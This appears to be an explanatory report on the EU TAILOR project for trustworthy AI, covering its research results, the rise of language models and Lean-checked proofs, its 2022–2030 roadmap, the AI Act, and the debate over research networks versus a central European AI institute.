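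On the spanner problem, all three algorithms found the same formula. An agent is stuck if the loose nuts and the spanners left behind together outnumber the usable spanners. For example, an agent with three loose nuts and five usable spanners, three of them left behind, is stuck because six is more than five. The formula was right on every test case, while most of the standard methods recognised between 0 and 13% of the dead ends, and the best one 31%. Because people can read the formula, they can also prove that it is correct for every version of the problem, with a corridor of any length, which testing could not establish.

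The results were weaker elsewhere. On a transport problem called Nomystery, the decision tree found 92% of the dead ends, but 35% of the situations it labelled as dead ends were solvable. A planner that relied on it could discard good plans. The algorithm designed to avoid false alarms was right 87% of the time on this problem but found only 12% of the dead ends. It guaranteed no false alarms on the training examples, but not on new ones. All six problems came with complete formal descriptions, so the study did not involve perception or messy data.

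A second paper from 2021, *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, is about the damage agents do while pursuing a goal. It uses SafeLife, a grid world where cells live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns reward by creating living cells in marked places. The grid also contains green cells that the agent should leave alone, but it loses no reward for destroying them. A side-effect score of 0 means the green cells are undisturbed, and 1 means they are all gone.

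The researchers compared a random agent with two common learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, and tested each version on 13,000 levels.

| Agent | Training steps | Levels passed | Average reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 9.7% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
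| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.70 | 0.24 |

More training made DQN much better at the task without making it safer. PPO's side effects fell at first and then stopped falling. The least harmful agent was the DQN version that passed the fewest levels, perhaps because it moved very little. The more capable PPO agents did the most damage in levels where they earned a middling reward, and the researchers suspected that the agents only partly knew what to do there.

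This supports a form of adjustable autonomy. In a follow-up study, *How Sure to Be Safe?*, agents switched to a safety policy when their confidence fell below a threshold, which improved the available trade-offs between performance and safety. The evidence for integration is weaker. The agents damaged the green cells because the reward didn't account for them. Nothing in the same goal would have led a logical planner to spare them either, because reasoning can enforce only the rules that someone has written down.

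Both of the 2021 papers acknowledge TAILOR's grant alongside other funders.

### Learning and reasoning in social contexts

The third technical programme dealt with multi-agent systems, in which several programs, robots or people interact. The partners wanted agents to negotiate, share resources fairly and model one another's intentions. They also wanted agents to judge whether others deserve trust, especially before learning from them.

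Advice that is good for one user can be bad when a thousand users follow it. Suppose the first route takes 10 minutes when empty and one minute longer for every 100 cars, while the second always takes 12. If a navigation service sends all 1,000 drivers down the first route, they each need 20 minutes. With 200 drivers on it, both routes take 12 minutes and nobody gains by switching. This is an equilibrium, but not the best outcome, because with only 100 drivers on the first route, those drivers would need 11 minutes and everyone else would still need 12.

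An optimiser can find this solution but can't determine which 100 drivers deserve the faster route. The service also has to stop the others from switching to it. The partners' call for "trustworthy equilibria" covers both problems, neither of which would appear in a test of a single agent.

### Automated AI

The fourth programme, automated AI, included the Freiburg group's work on automated machine learning. The field grew out of algorithm selection, which uses data on past performance to pick a method for a new problem. Suppose one solver takes 1 second on scheduling problems and 100 seconds on routing problems, and for another solver the times are reversed. On an equal mix of problems, either solver alone averages 50.5 seconds, while a selector that picks the faster one 90% of the time averages 10.9 seconds. Algorithm configuration also tunes each solver's settings.

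To choose well, the selector must recognise which earlier problems a new one resembles. The roadmap calls this the "holy grail" of the field, because researchers had found good descriptions of many optimisation problems but not of datasets for machine learning.

The partners expected automated AI to contribute to trust by detecting when a system has become unreliable, adapting it to new conditions, and balancing accuracy against goals such as fairness and simplicity. If no safe adjustment exists, the software should warn the user to call an expert. All this requires reliable measures of the goals. Software cannot optimise a goal that lacks such a measure, as accountability does, and may optimise accuracy instead.

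### The challenge from language models

The project's partners added a chapter on foundation models (large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks) to the roadmap because these models had become prominent only after the project was planned. They attributed some of the incoherence of language models to a lack of integration with formal knowledge. They wrote that this lack prevented the models from performing logical reasoning "or even very simple deductions". Heintz's slides from April 2024 still list counting and drawing logical conclusions among the things ChatGPT cannot do.

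This diagnosis did not last. In September 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American, they sometimes give a fluid infinite speed at certain points. In October, the company's AI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are.

Language models have also caught up with conventional planners in planning, one of TAILOR's subjects. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested both on 360 newly created tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planner 234. When the researchers replaced meaningful names in the tasks with meaningless ones, the language models did worse, though Gemini remained competitive. This suggests that the models rely partly on what the names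 mean, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. Seipp had also worked on the dead-end formulas, five years before Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared.

Adding a symbolic planner still helps some language models, but for others the benefit has almost disappeared. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), the planner raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 76.6% to 91.6% and greatly reduced the variation between types of task. GPT-5.4 also improved substantially, reaching 100% on three of four types, but Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without the planner.

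*REASON* (2026), a paper on speeding up neuro-symbolic systems, reports that these systems consistently beat language models of similar size on complex reasoning, and that small ones can match much larger models. This is good evidence that combining learning and reasoning saves computing power, but weaker evidence that the combination is necessary, since a developer with enough money can use the larger model.

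Defenders of the thesis could reply that the best AI systems are already hybrids. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Thanapalasingam and van Harmelen, 2026) analyses both Google DeepMind's Alpha systems and language models that use tools in neuro-symbolic terms. This description is reasonable, but it makes the thesis less informative, because if a language model that calls a calculator counts as integration, almost any useful system would count as evidence that integration works.

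The roadmap's other criticisms of foundation models do not depend on whether the models can reason. The partners wrote that the models absorb biases from their training data and give no insight into their internal structure, and that tests often report a final score without describing the errors. A model that proves theorems can still be biased, and its mathematics score would not reveal the bias. The criticism about internal structure is now somewhat dated, since researchers can now trace some of the computations inside language models.

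### Proofs checked by Lean

Symbolic software often checks new proofs. One example is Lean, a formal language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code is correct. An author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The same rules apply whether the author is a person or an AI.

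OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof with a Lean version that anyone can check by machine, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes that AI could by then write Lean code so well that a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir".

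Fortnow also describes the October result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be true. Under the hypothesis, there is some constant c > 0 for which every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) on a formula with n variables. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √log n) time, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. Since log log n grows more slowly than √log n, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c > 0.

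OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. It still refutes the hypothesis, but the difference shows why readers must compare the formal statement with the claim in the text. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) also points out the need to check what a machine-checked proof formally states. A commenter on Fortnow's blog warns that definitions are easy to get wrong, and that with a wrong definition "everything is wrong".

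The proof assistant Lean supports part of TAILOR's thesis. A language model can produce a convincing but false proof, but users don't have to trust the model because Lean checks the proof. The guarantee comes from symbolic reasoning, as the partners said it would. But they wanted to integrate learning and reasoning tightly, and here the two can remain almost separate, with a learned model finding the proof and Lean accepting or rejecting it. The partners underestimated what learned models could do without built-in formal knowledge.

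In the original argument, guarantee and explanation go together, but a Lean proof can give a very strong guarantee while explaining little to a mathematician. Fortnow notes that researchers now use Lean to claim a theorem before they have written it up in an explainable way. After the October result, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each published a simpler proof, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to readers who want to understand the argument.

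### Checking outside mathematics

Some other fields can use the same division of labour. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), a language model writes Python code that guides a conventional planner's search. Poor code may slow the search, but the planner takes only permitted steps, so any plan it finds is valid. However, the plan is valid only for the task as formally described, so if the description omits a locked door, a robot following the plan may be unable to get through.

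Software is a promising case because a program is a formal object and people can often state precisely what it should do. Medicine and law are harder because a good treatment or a fair decision has no complete formal definition, and the facts usually arrive as text, images or speech. *CPUNeSy* (2026), which tests a neuro-symbolic method on legal and medical questions, warns that a model can misread a contract or clinical note even when the later inference passes verification.

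For example, a doctor may write that a patient has "no known allergy to penicillin, but reacted to amoxicillin in 2019". If a model records only that the patient has no penicillin allergy, a checker can correctly conclude that the rules permit a drug that could be dangerous. A second model might catch the omission, but its reading of the note would not be a proof either.

*CPUNeSy* recommends that applications show the source of each fact, identify the checker, and distinguish checked answers from fallback answers. A doctor could then compare a recorded allergy with the original note before prescribing a drug.

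## The roadmap and its place in EU policy

TAILOR's Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap sets out priorities for research on trustworthy AI from 2022 to 2030, well beyond the end of the project. The partners wrote it largely for the European Commission, whose multi-year work programmes determine what research the EU funds.

### How the partners wrote it

The main authors were Michela Milano of the University of Bologna and Marc Schoenauer of Inria. The team started by reading other research agendas, including one from 2020 by the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership, in which the Commission works with companies and researchers. Milano had co-edited that agenda too.

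TAILOR set up an editorial board and extended it to include the leaders of the research and industry work packages. The extended board received a questionnaire, but TAILOR reports that there were too few answers to build a complete roadmap. TAILOR made more progress by holding a workshop in each research programme. More than 80 people discussed the first draft at another workshop in February 2022. In June, according to TAILOR's *Contribute to the Roadmap for Trustworthy AI 2020-2030* (2022), members of the network could send in comments, while other AI projects had to wait for version 2.

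This procedure put specialists in charge of each subject, but it also let each programme recommend its own work. Three of the roadmap's twelve recommendations are about automated AI.

### The industry workshops

TAILOR also led three workshops with HumanE-AI-Net, VISION and CLAIRE, on the public sector, mobility and healthcare. Altogether, 180 experts from research, industry and politics took part.

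The public-sector experts wanted a certification scheme and a register of algorithms. They also discussed whether suppliers should publish their source code. Authorities need some openness to ensure accountability, but the code may be the supplier's most valuable asset. The experts suggested balancing these two concerns project by project.

The mobility workshop highlighted a difficulty in certifying self-driving cars, which may need to break a traffic rule in an emergency, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a cyclist. Forbidding this would make the car less safe, but allowing it means that testers can't simply check the car's behaviour against the traffic code. Someone also has to specify which emergencies justify which violations.

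The healthcare experts accepted opaque models in genomics research, where such models had proved useful, but wanted fully explainable systems for treating patients. They also discussed federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. This is fairly easy with a few hospitals whose computers are always online. But with thousands of smartwatches, the devices online most often contribute most of the data, so the model may fit their owners better than other users. Developers would also struggle to test the finished model, because many of the devices would have deleted their data by then.

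The best support for TAILOR's thesis at the workshops came from work on rare diseases. These have too few patients for a model to learn from data alone, so the experts proposed adding existing biomedical knowledge in symbolic form.

### Objectives and recommendations

The roadmap has three objectives. The partners wanted to strengthen and enlarge the network of research centres, to advance the science of trustworthy AI and turn it into technical requirements for industry, and to promote collaboration between researchers, companies, governments and citizens. Their recommendations fall into three areas:

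| Area | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Methods to measure how trustworthy a system is | Tools that audit systems continuously and correct problems |
| Science | Formal languages that people can interpret; agents that combine explicit models with data; better benchmarks and tools for automated AI | Agents that recognise when a decision needs human supervision; software models of beliefs, goals and emotions; automated AI that is safe for non-experts |
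| Innovation | Hybrid methods that developers can reuse in several fields; explanations suited to different users | Design and verification against legal, social and technical criteria |

Most of these goals are sensible, but the list doesn't rank them or give costs or deadlines. A funding body that can afford four of the twelve could not use it to decide which four to choose. The partners knew this, and wrote that a second and final version would contain a clear plan.

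TAILOR probably never published a second version of its roadmap. In December 2024, more than three months after the project ended, its notice *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap 2022-2030* (2024) still described the roadmap as the first version. In the same notice, TAILOR promised regular updates and arrangements to continue the roadmap after the project.

### The case for European language models

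None of the twelve recommendations mentions foundation models, although the partners argued in a separate chapter that Europe should build its own. Language models were already part of chatbots and translation software, which the partners considered critical to European unity, and most of the models' developers were outside Europe. The partners thought European models would make it easier to settle who is accountable for a model's output, how to deal with bias, and how to improve factual accuracy.

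They also worried about smaller languages. The multilingual models of the time covered at most 100 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and performed much worse than models trained on one language. This is a good reason to support more languages, but not necessarily to train a model from scratch, since European developers could adapt a foreign one if its owner allowed it. Reducing dependence on foreign companies, however, does require European models.

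Cost was the main obstacle. The partners cited $12 million as the cost of one training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. TAILOR's entire EU grant was about the same amount. They wrote that a single academic institution usually could not afford this, but that Europe as a whole had the expertise and the hardware. The supercomputer JUWELS, for example, had more than 4,000 graphics processors. They therefore proposed pooling expertise and hardware, and named the OpenGPT-X project as a first step.

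After TAILOR ended, *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2026) still calls the capacity to build and deploy large models the most limiting factor for Europe. It is the latest agenda of the AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra), which represents the private side of the partnership with the Commission. It recommends open European language models that comply with privacy and copyright law and reflect both cultural and linguistic differences.

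### The AI Act

The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 and its proposal for the AI Act of April 2021 both influenced the roadmap, which came too late to influence either. The partners took the seven requirements from the White Paper, which had adopted them from the 2019 ethics guidelines. They also planned to use the proposed Act's definition of high-risk systems to identify the industries that the requirements would affect most.

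The partners could still have influenced later changes to the proposal. In October 2022, while the EU was negotiating the Act, Törneholm (2022) reported in *The TAILOR roadmap for trustworthy AI* that Heintz thought legal specialists wrote many of the EU's proposals without expert knowledge of AI. Heintz wanted researchers to tell legislators what is currently possible, and described the roadmap as a step towards technical standards.

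This argument is reasonable, but it has limits. Heintz himself asked whether justice means giving everyone equal resources or giving everyone what they need to reach the same level. AI researchers have no special authority on that question, but they can tell legislators whether a system could satisfy either definition and how much accuracy it would lose by doing so.

The content of the final Act suggests that the 2019 guidelines influenced it more than the roadmap did. For example, the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which is one of the guidelines' seven requirements but not one of TAILOR's six dimensions. Heintz's influence on the law therefore probably came mostly from his work in the High-Level Expert Group.

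The high-risk rules cover systems such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and keep technical records. These duties were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

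One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which depend on the kind of measurements the roadmap had called for, were not ready.

### Influence on research funding

The roadmap had a more direct route into EU research funding through a joint research agenda, which TAILOR and five other networks published in September 2023. The joint agenda complements those that four of the six networks, including TAILOR, had already written, according to AI Networks of Excellence's *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023). TAILOR and ELISE led the work on the joint agenda.

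A new version of the joint agenda followed in 2024, with nine research challenges. The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* describes safe, reliable and trustworthy foundation models as a new priority, with attention to their effects on AI research and to regulatory compliance. The 2022 roadmap had a chapter on foundation models but no recommendation about them. The joint agenda is therefore the closest thing to the update TAILOR had promised, although it expresses the position of several networks.

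The Commission calls the joint agenda a "significant contribution" to Adra's roadmap for EU research funding. This is the best evidence that TAILOR's work reached EU policy, but the Commission doesn't identify any recommendation that came from TAILOR. A footnote in Adra's January 2026 agenda refers readers to the joint agenda without discussing it.

The overlap in authors is easier to show, since Heintz is one of the three editors of the 2026 agenda and Schoenauer is a contributor. The agenda's list of properties under trustworthy AI is also nearly the same as TAILOR's, and includes safety, robustness, explainability, privacy, fairness and sustainability. Heintz and colleagues also recommend ways to measure trustworthiness and describe neuro-symbolic AI as a great opportunity for Europe.

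These similarities don't prove that the roadmap influenced anyone. The same people may have written down the same opinions twice. Some ideas in the roadmap may also have come from the partnership's 2020 agenda, which TAILOR's team had studied beforehand. The Commission contributed to the 2026 agenda, so some of the advice it receives from Adra may repeat its own views.

Adra's agenda affects who gets funding. When the Commission invited proposals for further networks in 2022, it asked for research on subjects from the partnership's latest agenda that would also complement the existing networks, according to the call on CORDIS. But the latest edition at the time was from 2020, so this call shows the partnership's influence, not that of TAILOR's roadmap.

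Any such plan also becomes outdated quickly. Heintz and colleagues point out that an author may have to predict the next important discovery three years ahead, in a field where results from 2021 already seem old. TAILOR had this problem from the start. Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation model" in the summer of 2021, when the project was less than a year old.

### The networks after TAILOR

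The Commission counts nine networks of excellence in AI and robotics, in which the EU has invested more than €100 million. The ICT-48 call accounts for up to €50 million of that. This leaves at least €50 million for the five later networks, an average of about €10 million each, which is slightly less than TAILOR received.

The five are ELSA, for secure and safe AI; ELIAS, for sustainable AI; ENFIELD, for green and trustworthy AI; dAIEDGE, for AI that runs on local devices instead of in data centres; and euROBIN, for robotics. euROBIN organises competitions in which teams earn points for their own robots and also when other teams successfully reuse their software. This rewards cooperation directly, whereas TAILOR mostly paid for people to meet.

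The later networks cover much of the same subject matter as TAILOR. ELSA's research agenda, published by CISPA, a German research centre for information security, calls for work on the trade-offs within trustworthy AI, as the roadmap had, and on what may be impossible, partly to avoid false promises. There is also some organisational continuity, since ELSA and euROBIN helped TAILOR write the joint agenda.

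But the networks still write separate plans. ELIAS published its own, *ELIAS Pathways to Responsible and Sustainable AI* (Sebe, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025, two years after the first joint agenda.

TrustLLM, the European language model project that Heintz coordinates, is the most direct continuation of the roadmap's call for European models.

### Many centres or one institute?

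Some critics think Europe needs a single large institute, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, more than it needs further networks. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, makes the case in detail in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*. It argues that advanced AI research benefits from having computers and talented people in one place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all work this way. Even the Chinese company DeepSeek, known for its efficient models, needed infrastructure worth billions of dollars. European universities train excellent researchers, but many leave for places where they can work on large projects.

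The think tank also argues that some research may become dangerous in the wrong hands as AI becomes more powerful, and that one institute can control access to it more easily than dozens of universities can.

The examples of successful companies are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show that concentration can work but not how often it fails. The comparison with CERN is also imperfect. Physicists have to share a particle accelerator because there is only one of its kind, whereas AI researchers can use a distant computer over the internet. The argument about talent is better, because remote access doesn't give a researcher nearby colleagues or a competitive salary.

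On the other side, Heintz and colleagues argue that Europe already has centres as good as any in the world, but that these are not visible enough. A network can offer young researchers a wider choice of problems, partners and careers than any one centre. Adra's agenda also describes basic research as inherently unpredictable, which is a good reason to fund many approaches rather than a single institute that might commit all its money to the wrong method.

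The Commission credits the first generation of networks with close to 4,000 publications. If those are the four ICT-48 networks, the EU spent about €12,500 per publication. As with TAILOR's papers, other funders probably paid for most of the research, so this figure isn't evidence that networks are more efficient than an institute, which would have to pay its researchers in full.

The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Heintz and colleagues concede that loose federations "will most likely never" match a central effort to build a large language model, because coordination makes them too slow and expensive. They also complain that earlier networks were too broad and made little attempt to align their work. The Centre for Future Generations wants a central institute that also coordinates teams across Europe. Directors would choose these teams for specific projects, with deadlines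 and considerable freedom to move money.

Europe would need a concentrated effort to train one very large model, but networks are probably better for doctoral training and for basic research on many different methods. Whether Europe needs a leading model of its own badly enough to pay for it is unresolved.

In May 2024, the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reported that the EU had little success in developing its AI industry and research. Since 2015, venture capital investment had been lower than in the United States and China. The auditors found that the Commission had increased spending on AI research but had no proper system for monitoring the results.

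Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that EU bodies had funded three separate projects to classify AI research without telling them to work together. The audit covered the years up to 2022. In 2023–24, VISION, the project meant to coordinate the networks, developed another classification for its map of European AI, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*.

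The auditors' main complaint was that nobody had an overview of the projects, so this is an argument for one institute only if that institute would also have authority over the rest. The auditors wanted performance targets specifically for AI, which would at least make it possible to compare networks with an institute. The Commission refused because it said such targets might not suit a technology that changes so fast. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, agreed with the auditors that measurable targets were necessary, as long as they didn't create extra work for researchers.

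The EU's own answer is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes it as a "CERN for AI", but it is a virtual institute with no central laboratory. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* (2025) reports that a pilot with €107 million began in November 2025. RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, when ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) announced the search for scientific advisers.

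Most of RAISE is about using AI in other sciences. The part closest to TAILOR is a network of AI research institutes, for which the Commission invited proposals in 2026. According to CORDIS's *Apply AI*, the institutes will write a joint research agenda, supervise doctoral students together and involve outside laboratories, much as TAILOR did. But the entry requirements are stricter, since each participant must have its own legal status and facilities and must prove its excellence by objective criteria. The agenda must also include explicit targets and milestones for the next five years, which TAILOR's roadmap lacked.

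This network has a budget of €17 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI*. That is €5 million more than TAILOR received, but a tiny fraction of what DeepSeek needed.
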